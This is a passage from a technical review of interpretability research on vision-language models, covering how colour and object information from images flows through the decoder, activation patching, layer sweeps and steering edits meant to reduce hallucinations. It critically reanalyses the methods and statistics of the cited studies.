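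They also compared the seven smaller models with each other, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. Encoding strength barely correlated with the success rate (ρ = 0.198), while the gap between the two final logits correlated with it strongly (ρ = 0.847). The second correlation is almost true by definition, because a success is an example in which the visible colour's final logit is higher, so a model with a larger average gap will usually have more successes. The first is less reliable because it compares raw distances between models whose states differ greatly in scale (178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus-Pro against 3.8 in LLaVA-Next). The comparisons within each model are better evidence than either correlation. Over all 3,451 pairs of a model and an example, encoding strength predicted success with an AUC of 0.528, hardly better than guessing.

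The distance between the blue and yellow runs also grew all the way to the final layer, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues read as a sign that the decoder never suppresses the visual signal. *How Vision Becomes Language*, by contrast, finds that in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, the information that only the image supplies peaks in early layers and then declines, while information from the language side rises sharply in late layers. Both findings can be right, because once the decoder has translated the banana's colour into something close to the word "blue", the two runs can be far apart even though little specifically visual information remains.

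### Swapping in a yellow banana

These results don't show that the decoder uses the information a probe can read. For example, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 on a picture of apples and found numbers at background positions, as if the model had stored a count there. When they ablated those tokens, the model's description stayed the same and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens output.

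Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses visual information. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run in 100 colour examples per model and counted how often the answer flipped from blue to yellow. They patched shortly before the average crossover, for instance at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 18 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

The flip rate of 60 to 84% comes from patching every position, and a little algebra shows why it says almost nothing about the chosen layer. Let H be the states at all positions after that layer, and let g be everything the model does from there to the first word of its answer. The two pictures give

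answer to blue = g(H_blue)

answer to yellow = g(H_yellow)

Patching all positions replaces H_blue with H_yellow, so the result is g(H_yellow), the model's ordinary answer to a yellow banana. The same would happen at layer 2 or layer 30. The flip rate therefore mostly reflects how often the model calls the blue banana blue and the yellow one yellow. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also emphasise that no answer flipped from yellow to blue in 900 patched examples, which is expected because the patch came from a yellow banana.

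Patching only some of the positions is more informative because a single run then contains conflicting information from the two bananas. Patching only the image tokens preserved nearly the whole effect in the LLaVA models, DeepSeek-Janus-Pro and all three larger models. Patching only the text tokens flipped between 0 and 2% of answers. At this depth, the later layers therefore still take the colour from the image tokens, which can override any information already in the text positions.

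Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B are exceptions, keeping only 70% and 81% of the effect when only the image tokens are patched. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching everything changed 82 answers, patching the image tokens alone changed 57, and patching the text tokens alone changed none. The other 25 answers stayed blue unless both sets of tokens were patched, so the model apparently had two usable copies of the colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that this architecture moves some visual information into text positions. These two models also have the latest crossovers of those they patched, which may have contributed by giving the colour more layers in which to spread.

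### Why patching the last token did nothing

Patching only the last token, a standard technique for text-only language models, can also work in vision-language models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports that it works on a set of recoloured pictures, but it flipped only 0 to 1% of answers when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried it on the same set. They conclude that the technique fails in vision-language models because the visual information is spread over many image tokens, but that is too broad given the other paper's result.

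Those experiments measure a patch with a restoration score:

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

Δ is the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the visible colour. The source run supplies the patch and the target run receives it. Suppose Δ is 4 in the source run and −2 in the target run, and the patch raises the target run's Δ to 1. Then R is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, which means the patch closed half of the gap in Δ between the runs.

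One version of the experiment, used by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, keeps the question fixed and changes the picture. Most of the restoration takes place in a window of 7 to 16 layers that starts 52 to 76% of the way through the decoder, depending on the model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched LLaVA-1.5-7B earlier than this, at layer 12 of 32 (38% of depth). The most likely explanation for their null result is that information about the colour had not yet reached the last token.

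In the main version, the picture stays the same and the question changes from what colour the strawberry is "here" to what colour a strawberry "usually" is. In LLaVA-Next-7B, copying the last token's activation from the "here" run into the "usually" run flips half the answers by layer 12. The reverse patch doesn't flip half until layer 31. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* presents this gap as evidence that the visible answer is the default and that remembered knowledge overrides it later.

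The lens suggests the opposite order. When Golovanevsky and colleagues showed LLaVA-Next a recoloured object and asked about the colour of "most" such objects, the usual colour rose in the middle to late layers and the visible one overtook it near the end. But the samples differ, because the patching study kept only pictures on which the model answered both questions correctly (80 of 467 for LLaVA-Next). This excluded cases in which the model wrongly gave the visible colour. The methods also measure different things. The lens shows which word would rank first if the model stopped at a given layer, while patching shows what the remaining layers do with the state, so a word can lead in the lens for ten layers without determining the answer.

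### Steering towards the picture

If the decoder represents the colour but doesn't use it, steering should help. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried steering on three models, using 200 pictures to compute the edit and 293 to test it. Their linear method, a standard one, subtracts the average activations for the original pictures from those for the recoloured pictures and adds the difference at every token position in one layer.

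Their other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a state as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. They raised the values of the 50 features most associated with recoloured pictures and lowered those of the 50 most associated with ordinary ones. They added only the resulting change to the original state. In pilot runs, replacing the whole state with the autoencoder's reconstruction had reduced baseline accuracy by 2 to 5%, because the reconstruction loses information.

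InternVL2-8B improved the most, from 83.6 to 87.4% accuracy (3.8 percentage points), with the autoencoder at layer 3. This edit corrected 14 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong, while linear steering in the same model corrected 16 and made 6 wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B did best with linear steering at layer 6, which raised its accuracy by 3.4 points, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 2.0 points from the autoencoder at layer 4. These results are for the best of five layers in each model, chosen along with the strength of the edit. The paper describes no separate set of pictures for making these choices, so some of the gain may be luck. Its results table covers only the best layer for each model and leaves out the set-ups that made results worse.

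Steering worked at layers well before the crossover, where the lens shows the answer changing, but had little effect near it. In InternVL2-8B, linear steering gained 3.4 points at layer 3, nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 points at layer 26. The paper calls layer 26 the crossover, although its own table puts it at 21. This is an early example of steering becoming less effective with depth, which other studies measure more carefully.

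The gains may also be small because the vector averages over blue bananas, orange elephants and hundreds of other objects. At best it represents something like "this object has an unusual colour" rather than a specific colour such as blue, so the model still has to identify the right colour.

Golovanevsky and colleagues got much larger effects by editing only the last token, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that steering did nothing. Golovanevsky's team derived their vector from two questions about the same recoloured picture, one about "this" strawberry and one about "most" strawberries. Adding the difference changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the expected value to the visible one. But the vector works like a request to report what the picture shows, which the models could already do. Asked about "this" object, they named the altered colour correctly more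 than 80% of the time, and most of their errors were between similar colours such as gold and orange. Rewording the question would have had much the same effect as the edit. The 92.5% result therefore shows that the last token controls which source the model answers from, and it shouldn't be compared with the 3.8 points because the two methods were trying to fix different problems.

### Earlier work on the route from image to answer

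Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied factual questions about photographs, such as which city "this building" is in for a photograph of the Space Needle. They replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", which made the picture irrelevant and lowered the probability of "Seattle". Then they copied states from the original run into the altered one, one layer or a few at a time, to see where the probability recovered. Researchers usually corrupt a text-only model's input by adding noise to a few word vectors, but adding noise to 576 image tokens made it hard to recover the answer at all.

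In LLaVA-7B, the feed-forward sublayers in layers 1 to 4 had the strongest effect, whereas in a text-only LLaMA model it was those in layers 4 to 7. LLaVA retrieves what it needs to know about the building in these early layers. Because the corruption changed the question but not the picture, the result is weaker evidence of where the model perceives the image. Basu and colleagues also measured how much each image token contributed through attention. Most of the transfer came from roughly the last 36 tokens, about a row and a half of the 24-by-24 grid, so the model may gather a summary at the bottom of the picture.

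Neo and colleagues tested that idea on LLaVA-1.5 by preventing the last row of image tokens from attending to the rest of the image, and performance didn't change. The model therefore didn't need a summary to identify an object, but their questions were simpler ("What is on the bed?"), so a summary might still matter for factual recall. Information about an object was mostly in the tokens at its location. Overwriting those tokens and their immediate neighbours, 33 on average, made the model fail on 87% of the open questions it had answered correctly, while overwriting 40 random tokens caused no failures.

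They also applied the lens to the image positions. At the best layer for each picture, usually about three quarters of the way through the decoder, an average of 23.7% of an object's positions decoded to the correct word for it. In Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. Most positions did not decode to the correct word, so the model could hardly depend on these words.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced how information moves by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens across nine neighbouring layers at a time. They measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.32 is a change of −60%. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image in roughly the first five layers lowered this probability by about 60% on average.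 Blocking the same attention around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% on most question types. The first drop depends mainly on image patches away from the objects in the question, while the second depends on patches showing those objects. In the middle layers, the information then moves from the question to the last token. Blocking the direct path from the image to the last token had little effect.

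In their lens readings, the lower-case answer rises around the middle of the decoder and later fades as the capitalised form replaces it. Anyone tracking only "blue" would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the answer.

This route seems to conflict with the patching results. It implies that the important information reaches the question tokens by about layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5-13B, yet patching the image tokens near the crossover, around layer 20, flipped every answer that full patching flipped, while patching the text flipped none. The tasks differ, which may explain the conflict, but both results could also hold together. Blocking attention prevents later layers from getting information from the image tokens, which may have little effect if earlier layers already supplied the same information. Patching makes the later information contradict the earlier information, and the later information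 may then determine the answer. If so, a connection that is unnecessary in normal use can still be an effective place to intervene.

### Lost on the way, or present and unused

For recoloured objects, the evidence better supports a failure to use the colour than a loss of it before the decoder. The probes could read the colour inside the decoder in most of these failures, so it had already passed through the encoder and the connector. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* supports the same general view with the opposite error, which better vision would not fix. Its models named the visible colour well when asked for it, but their accuracy fell to between 17.7 and 55.7% when they were shown a recoloured object and asked for its usual colour.

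However, the pictures are easy to perceive. Each shows one object on a plain background, in a colour chosen to be clearly different from the usual one. If nearly every picture provides a strong signal, variation in signal strength can't explain much about which answers fail. The finding that encoding doesn't predict success may therefore not carry over to a small object, a crowded chart or a dark photograph.

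Other work does find that visual information is lost along the way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* cites a study of CLIP, the type of vision encoder LLaVA uses, by Aravindan and colleagues (2025). The study links failures to combine objects and attributes correctly to single neurons that represent several features at once. If the encoder blurs a distinction, the decoder may be unable to recover it. The paper also cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found enough visual information for perception tasks in the decoder's middle layers but saw it degrade in later ones. This second loss falls between the two explanations, since the information reaches the decoder but deteriorates before the model answers. The scatter-plot fault that Tartaglini and colleagues place at the handoff from vision to language may be another such case.

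Failed perception and failed use may both contribute to the same error. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) gives a model a picture and a text passage that support different answers, and separately degrades each by blurring the picture or adding noise to the text. As one source gets worse, the model's preference shifts towards the other. The paper attributes much of the "blind faith in text" reported in earlier studies to stronger textual evidence, with a built-in bias towards one source adding to the effect or offsetting it. The remembered yellow of bananas could well compete with a picture in a similar way, although a remembered fact is not the same as a written passage. An error on a blurry picture of a blue banana would then involve both faults, because the blue signal reaches the decoder weaker and the decoder gives it less weight.

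## The same edit applied at successive decoder layers

When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered InternVL2-8B at layer 3, they corrected some of its colour errors, but steering it at layer 19 brought no improvement. They computed a new vector for each layer, so the direction of the edit changed along with its location, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Zhou and colleagues instead apply one operation at successive decoder layers, keeping its size the same each time.

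### How the sweep works

The test questions are yes-or-no claims about a picture, such as "the bus is yellow". At the chosen layer, the edit deletes the visual contribution to the residual stream. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the effect is the distance between the model's final output with and without the edit:

D(l) = KL(p ‖ p_l)

Here p is the model's ordinary distribution over next tokens, p_l is the distribution after an edit at layer l, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model normally gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.10. If the edit lowers "Yes" to 0.60, D is about 0.23, and if it lowers "Yes" only to 0.89, D is about 0.0005. D measures change of any kind, so an edit that ruins a correct answer can score as highly as one that repairs a wrong answer.

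The deleted contribution may be large at one layer and small at another, so Zhou and colleagues rescale each edit d to a fixed root-mean-square size r:

d' = r · d / RMS(d), where RMS(d) = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²) / n)

If the deletion is (3, 4) at one layer and (0.3, 0.4) at another, the first is ten times larger, but rescaling makes them identical. Any remaining difference in effect must come from something other than the size of the edit.

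The correction is incomplete, though. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so an edit of fixed size is a smaller fraction of the state in a late layer than in an early one, which could explain some of the drop in effect. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that edits of equal size can differ in direction and in how they spread through later layers.

### Where the effect drops

The sweep covers six models from three families and uses the same 120 questions for each. Zhou and colleagues use 48 questions to locate a boundary, then fix it and measure the effect on the other 72, which come from different images. They call it the Evidence Anchoring Boundary. It is the earliest layer after the peak effect that meets two conditions:

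- the average effect over three neighbouring layers is below 10% of the peak;
- the 75th percentile of the effects in the remaining layers is also below 10% of the peak.

The second condition keeps a brief dip from counting as the boundary.

| Model | Decoder layers | Boundary layer | Share of depth | Effect before the boundary relative to after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 12 | 38% | 13.88 (11.52–16.49) |
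| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13 | 33% | 13.78 (10.98–17.97) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 60 | 33 | 55% | 26.10 (22.24–30.74) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 16 | 57% | 17.54 (15.22–20.42) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 40 | 63% | 18.24 (14.89–22.59) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 18 | 50% | 24.95 (22.02–28.50) |

A layer number doesn't carry over from one model to another. Layer 16 is at the boundary in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but well before it in the 32B version, although the boundary is at a similar fraction of the total depth in both.

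The ratios show that the early and late layers differ on new images, but not that the change is sudden. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, the effect could peak at layer 1 and then fall by exactly 20% per layer. The rule would still put a boundary at layer 12, and the average effect before it would be about 20 times the average after it, which is in the middle of the range in the table. Zhou and colleagues agree that a smooth decline can satisfy their rule, and they did not test whether a sharp break fits the data better.

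In the same imaginary model, a 20% cut-off would move the boundary to layer 9 and a 5% cut-off to layer 15. Zhou and colleagues don't report how their own boundaries move with the cut-off. The intervals in the table measure uncertainty in the ratio with the boundary held fixed, so they don't measure how precisely the sweep locates the layer.

The ratios may also overstate the underlying change in the answers, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in probability when shifts are small. If the ratios are in units of D, a 16-fold drop in effect corresponds to about a fourfold drop in the probability change. An edit beyond the boundary is much weaker, but it may still be useful.

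### Losing leverage before the answer settles

The edit stops working before the model has settled on its answer, so a settled answer can't be the reason it fails. Zhou and colleagues read the answer at each layer with the logit lens and with a tuned lens, which adds a small learned correction to make intermediate states easier to read. They looked for the layer after which the reading stays in agreement with the final answer, and found that the readings kept improving past the boundary where the edit stops working.

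A likely explanation is that the decoder copies the visual information it needs to the text positions before the later edits. Suppose the question tokens have picked up the colour of the bus from the image tokens by layer 12. The later layers still have to compare that colour with the claim and turn the result into "Yes" or "No", so the lens reading keeps changing. But they can use the copy at the text positions, so the model no longer needs the original that an edit at layer 15 deletes.

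Zhou and colleagues don't trace this copying, but Zhang and colleagues' attention-blocking experiments fit the account. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention between the question and the image did most of its damage in roughly the first ten layers, before that model's boundary at layer 13.

The patching experiments fit the boundary rule less well. In the same model, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the image tokens shortly before the crossover (the layer where the visible colour overtakes the expected one), which comes at about layer 20, and still flipped 73% of answers. Under the rule, edits at layer 20 should have little effect. But deletion, like blocked attention, only removes information, whereas patching supplies a contradictory version. Patching also replaces the whole state of each image token, with no limit on the size of the change. The boundary is therefore best understood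 as a property of one model and one edit. Zhou and colleagues restrict it in the same way and report no test of whether it holds for other edits.

Attention maps can't replace measuring an edit's effect. In one example with a question about a bowl, LLaVA-1.5-7B still attended to the area around the bowl at layer 24, twice the depth of the model's boundary, and InternVL3.5-8B did so at layer 30.

### The yellow bus

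The sweep shows where an edit changes the output. The subtraction experiment in the same paper asks when a change is an improvement. For each claim c, the model's preference for "Yes" is

M(c) = log p(Yes) − log p(No)

Zhou and colleagues compute this once with the real image and once with the image tokens replaced by an average, which gives a counterfactual preference M_cf. They then subtract:

G(c) = M(c) − M_cf(c)

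The idea is that whatever the model prefers without the particular picture is bias, and removing it leaves what the picture contributed. For a picture of a yellow bus, we can compare "the bus is yellow" with "the bus is red" by subtracting the score for red from the score for yellow. A positive number means yellow scores higher. The first row below uses illustrative scores from the paper, and the other two are invented to match.

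| Preference left without the picture | Original score | Score without the picture | After subtraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.10 | −0.25 | +0.15 | Wrong answer corrected |
| Yellow | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.15 | Right answer ruined |
| Neither | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | No change |

The second row shows the flaw in the idea, which is that a preference that remains without the picture may be right. Many buses are yellow, so a model's bias towards yellow is useful when the bus in the picture is yellow. Zhou and colleagues point out that the averaged image tokens may also retain some information about the picture, so the remaining preference may not come purely from language.

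The paper tests subtraction on pairs of competing claims about attributes. It calls a pair hard when the leftover preference favours the wrong claim. We can calculate the net number of pairs gained or lost from the percentages it gives.

| Model | Hard pairs | All other pairs | All pairs | Selective subtraction, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +70 of 521 | −80 of 1,857 | −10 (−0.42 points) | +37 (+1.56 points) |
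| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39 of 508 | −156 of 1,870 | −117 (−4.92 points) | +43 (+1.81 points) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +13 of 73 | −15 of 527 | −2 (−0.33 points) | +10 (+1.67 points) |

Applied to every pair, subtraction did clear harm in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The small losses in the other two models are within the margin of error.

The gains on the hard pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because Zhou and colleagues used the correct answers to select pairs in which the leftover preference favours the wrong claim. Subtracting that preference always moves the comparison towards the right claim, so the gain shows how many answers were close enough to flip. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't pick out these pairs.

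The selective version decides whether to subtract without using the correct answers. It first sorts questions by type. For attribute questions, it measures how far apart the leftover preferences for the competing claims are, how often subtraction would change the ranking, and whether the leftover preference keeps its direction when the wording or ablation method changes. It keeps the original answer unless the calibration images show that subtraction helps in such cases, and it has the option of subtracting only part of the preference. Zhou and colleagues set the rule on four fifths of the images and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every image.

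All three selective gains are statistically clear, though small. It is puzzling that selective subtraction gained 43 pairs in LLaVA-1.5-13B, while full subtraction gained only 39 on the hard pairs. If accuracy means ranking the right claim higher, the formula allows subtraction to correct errors only on the hard pairs, so accuracy may be scored differently.

Other types of question gave subtraction little to work with:

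- **Object presence.** For "Yes" answers, the subtracted score hardly helped to separate right from wrong once the model's original confidence was known. The AUC on the adversarial POPE questions was between 0.514 and 0.526, barely above chance.
- **Spatial relations.** Accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +0.4 points.
- **Direct contact between objects.** Accuracy fell by 5.32 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 15.96 in the 13B version. There were only 94 pairs, and only the second drop is statistically clear.

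For presence questions, Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the output scores by amplifying the difference between the final layer's scores and those read from an intermediate layer. This raised accuracy on adversarial POPE by 3.30 to 7.07 points in three models. But with the same settings, which were calibrated on presence questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 9.9 points on MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning.

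The sweep doesn't measure whether early edits improve answers, and the subtraction test doesn't vary the layer. So the boundary can rule out layers where this edit is weak, but it can't identify a layer where editing helps.

### Early edits to image tokens

The sweep varies only the layer. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, vary the token positions as well, editing the image tokens, the text tokens or both. They record activations from image-caption pairs and fit 8,192 overlapping clusters to them at each layer. Each cluster has a centre, m, and a label, such as rockets or polar bears, that another model writes after looking at typical members. To steer towards a concept, they move each selected activation part of the way to the centre:

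h' = (1 − a)h + a·m

The strength a ranges from 0.15 to 0.8. At 0.8, only a fifth of the original activation remains.

For edits to image tokens, the model is given a plain grey image and continues a short prompt. A judge model scores the text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Kachko and colleagues take the best edit strength for each concept and report the median score over concepts.

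In LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 8, steering image tokens scored 1.307 with concepts found mainly in image tokens and 1.244 with concepts found mainly in text tokens. Steering text tokens towards the image-token concepts scored 0.921. At layer 16, the image-token edit scored 1.261 and the text-token edit fell to 0.600. At layer 29, edits to image tokens alone largely failed. The pattern was similar in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the same kind of image-token edit scored 1.333 at layer 9 and largely failed at layer 27.

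The late failure agrees with the sweep, but the result at layer 16 doesn't. The boundary for LLaVA-1.5-7B is layer 12, yet four layers later an edit to the image tokens worked nearly as well as it had at layer 8. Three differences between the experiments could account for this:

- The centre of a cluster supplies a new concept, whereas Zhou and colleagues delete information.
- A grey image gives the text positions almost nothing specific to copy in the early layers, so the new concept has no competition.
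- The model writes a whole passage, and each new word can draw on the edited image tokens again. A yes-or-no answer gives the edit only one chance.

A real photograph would be a harder test. The scores also measure control rather than accuracy, since a model that describes rockets when shown a grey square gets a high score.

Kachko and colleagues also tried vectors derived only from text. For each concept, they subtracted the average activation for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences about the concept. When added to image tokens in LLaVA, these vectors scored 0.094 at layer 8 and 0.194 at layer 16 on concepts from the image side. They scored about 0.41 when added to text tokens at layer 16. These scores are all poor, but they suggest that a direction computed from sentences transfers badly to image positions in this model. The order partly reversed in the late layers, where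 the text-derived vectors often beat the cluster centres on concepts from the text side. Kachko and colleagues suggest that adding a vector can push a late activation further than moving it towards a centre can.

The amount of mixing between image and text representations at a layer was a poor predictor of how well steering worked there. In LLaVA, none of the 8,192 clusters at layer 8 contained a substantial share of both image and text tokens, compared with 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Yet steering across the two token types worked well at layer 8, and steering was weakest at layer 29.

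### When no early direction exists

Even if image-token edits work best early, they may not be possible at the first layer, because they require a direction for the behaviour at that layer and there may not be one.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of simulated traffic scenes that differ in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is on the road. They trained linear probes to distinguish the two versions in five small models, one of them in two training variants. They then used the probes' weights as steering vectors and asked the models to describe the scene.

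Each probe takes the averaged image tokens and the last token as input, so its weights split into one vector for each. Theodoridis and colleagues applied the edit at the earliest decoder layer where the probe was accurate. For the presence or number of objects, the paper's examples use layer 1 and edit only the image tokens. For the side of the road a pedestrian is on, or which of a truck's indicators is lit, they use layer 27 and edit the last token as well.

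| Concept changed | Success rate in five of the six models |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 94–100% |
| Traffic barrel present | 100% |
| One pedestrian to two | 74–98% |
| One barrel to two | 43–71% |
| Indicator side | 77–100% |
| Side of the road | 88–100% |

The sixth model, DriveFusionQA, often gave generic replies that left little to steer. Its pedestrian count changed in only 3 of 38 usable cases, even though probes could read the count well.

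These rates are generous because an edit counted as a success if any of five strengths produced the new description and left the rest of it accurate, and because cases where the original description didn't mention the concept were excluded. Still, adding a single vector to every image token at the first decoder layer can remove a pedestrian from a description while keeping the barn and cornfields.

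The indicator shows why layer 1 doesn't suit every concept. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole image, the probes could barely distinguish left from right until the middle of the decoder. Their accuracy, rescaled so that zero is chance, then jumped from about 10% to 90% within one or two layers. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes on the vision encoders of two models already had good accuracy at 5 metres. The early layers therefore encode the light's side by which image tokens show it. Steering with the same vector at every image token can't move the light to the other side, so it can only work after the decoder has turned this spatial arrangement into a single direction in activation space.

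Theodoridis and colleagues reason that by layer 27 the last token already contains the necessary information, so changing the image tokens alone would not be enough. That matches the failures at late layers in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. But they didn't compare token positions or search for the best layer, and the concept, layer and positions all changed together. We therefore can't tell from the high success rates how much editing the last token contributed.

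### Directions from the end of the prompt

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about depth, with the best directions coming from the middle and late layers. They take their directions from the last few chat-template tokens before the answer, which come after both the image and the question.

They separate hallucinations that people notice from those they miss. Forty volunteers had 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a description of a picture. An error counted as obvious if at least four of five people found it, and as elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For example, describing a cloudy sky as "cloudless" was an obvious error, and claiming that a boat was made of wood was an elusive one that only one person in five caught.

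For each type of error, Pang and colleagues subtracted the average activation for correct descriptions from the average for descriptions with that error. They did this at every layer and template position, then used validation examples to choose one of the resulting directions for each type. The edit projects the chosen direction out of the residual stream at 70 to 90% strength. The table shows the change in the probability that the model wrongly judges whether a description fits the picture.

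| Model | Error type used for the direction | Source layer (numbered from 0) and token | Obvious errors | Elusive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | 29 of 36, last | −32.1 points | −25.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive | 25 of 36, second to last | −19.6 | −16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | 20 of 28, fourth to last | −8.1 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive | 20 of 28, fifth to last | −17.4 | −15.1 |
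| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | 26 of 36, second to last | −35.3 | −26.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Elusive | 23 of 36, second to last | −17.5 | −19.4 |

At these settings, one direction works better on both types of error in each model, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it is the elusive one. Pang and colleagues argue that each direction works better on its own type of error, which isn't true here in absolute terms. The results do support a weaker version of their claim, because the elusive direction always does relatively better on elusive errors than on obvious ones.

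The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", so an edit can also make a wrong judgment less likely by making the model hedge. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the obvious direction reduced the probability of a wrong judgment on obvious errors by 32.1 points, but the probability of a right one rose by only 5.8. The other 26.3 points went to "Uncertain". In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, nearly all of the reduction went to correct judgments.

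The late layers in this study are compatible with the early boundary. A template token can only receive visual information through attention, so a direction for "this description doesn't match the picture" should appear at that token after the model has compared the two. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, source layers 25 and 29 come shortly after layers 21 to 23, where swapping the last prompt token began to shift answers in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*.

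The layer in the table is where Pang and colleagues found the direction, but they remove it at every layer, both before and after the attention sublayer. Their comparison of depths therefore tests which layer supplies the most useful direction. It doesn't measure the effect of an edit confined to layer 20, which could be much smaller.

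## Steering the vision encoder, the decoder, or both

An edit can also act before the image reaches the decoder. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues at Stanford published an early paired comparison of steering the vision encoder and steering the decoder. Their method, Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), adds a separate set of steering vectors to each. Each set alone reduced invented objects in captions by a similar amount, and using both reduced them further. Later studies found that VTI also shortens captions and weakens other abilities, so part of the reduction may have little to do with better use of the image.

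### Fifty pictures, two sets of vectors

The encoder half of VTI began with an experiment in which Liu and colleagues added slight noise to photographs and measured how much the encoder's features changed. Most features barely changed, but about 15% varied a lot. When they averaged the features over many noisy copies of a picture, the model hallucinated fewer objects, and the benefit grew with the number of copies. Adding noise without averaging increased hallucinations. They concluded that unstable image features cause some of the hallucinations.

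Averaging requires the encoder to process every picture many times, and it loses detail, so a linear probe on the averaged features reached only about 62% accuracy. VTI instead works out in advance how averaging changes the features. It compares the features of each of 50 pictures with the average features of 50 masked copies, and computes a separate vector for every encoder layer and patch position. For a new picture, VTI adds each vector, multiplied by a strength α, at its layer and position.

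The main text describes masking "a few patches", but the appendix gives a mask ratio of 0.99. If that is the share of patches hidden, each masked copy shows about 6 of LLaVA's 576 patches, and all 50 copies together show about 40% of the image. The vector would then point towards the features of a nearly blank image, which is hard to describe as a steadier view of the same scene.

The decoder half uses true and false captions for the 50 pictures. The false captions mention objects that GPT-3.5 listed as likely to appear alongside the real objects. In the pair the paper prints, a young man sits on a pile of luggage, and the false caption adds a passenger with a water bottle. The two captions also differ in length, with about 130 words in the true one and about 80 in the false one. VTI adds the resulting vector at every decoder layer, multiplied by a second strength, β.

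### Each edit alone, and both together

Liu and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions of 500 photographs. They used a strength of 0.4 when steering the encoder or the decoder alone. When steering both, they kept the decoder strength at 0.4 and halved the encoder strength to 0.2 so that captions stayed about the same length in all three conditions.

| Model | Edit | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Average length |
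|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Encoder only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Decoder only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 54.0 | 18.1 | 71.1 | 115.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Encoder only | 49.1 | 12.1 | 72.5 | 104.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Decoder only | 48.7 | 14.2 | 72.1 | 98.7 |
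| InstructBLIP | Both | 43.4 | 11.8 | 70.1 | 105.8 |

Most of these differences are too small to support Liu and colleagues' interpretation that the encoder edit is better at lowering CHAIR-I and the decoder edit is better at lowering CHAIR-S. With 500 captions, each CHAIR-S figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, about the same as the gap between the two edits in LLaVA-1.5. In InstructBLIP, the CHAIR-S gap is only 0.4 points, or two captions. Only the CHAIR-I difference in InstructBLIP, 12.1 against 14.2, looks substantial.

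The two edits don't seem to weaken each other when combined. In LLaVA-1.5, the decoder edit alone lowered CHAIR-S by 10.0 points and the encoder edit alone by 7.8. If halving the encoder strength halves its effect, the two together should lower CHAIR-S by 13.9 points, and the measured drop was 15.2. In InstructBLIP, the same calculation predicts a drop of about 7.8 points, and the measured drop was 10.6.

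Liu and colleagues also checked what each edit does inside the model. The encoder edit made the features less sensitive to disturbances in the image, and the probe stayed much more accurate than it had been after simple averaging. The decoder edit shifted attention from the text the model had already written to the image tokens. The edits therefore have different internal effects, but these checks don't show which edit is responsible for a given correction.

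### Why the scores don't rank the two places

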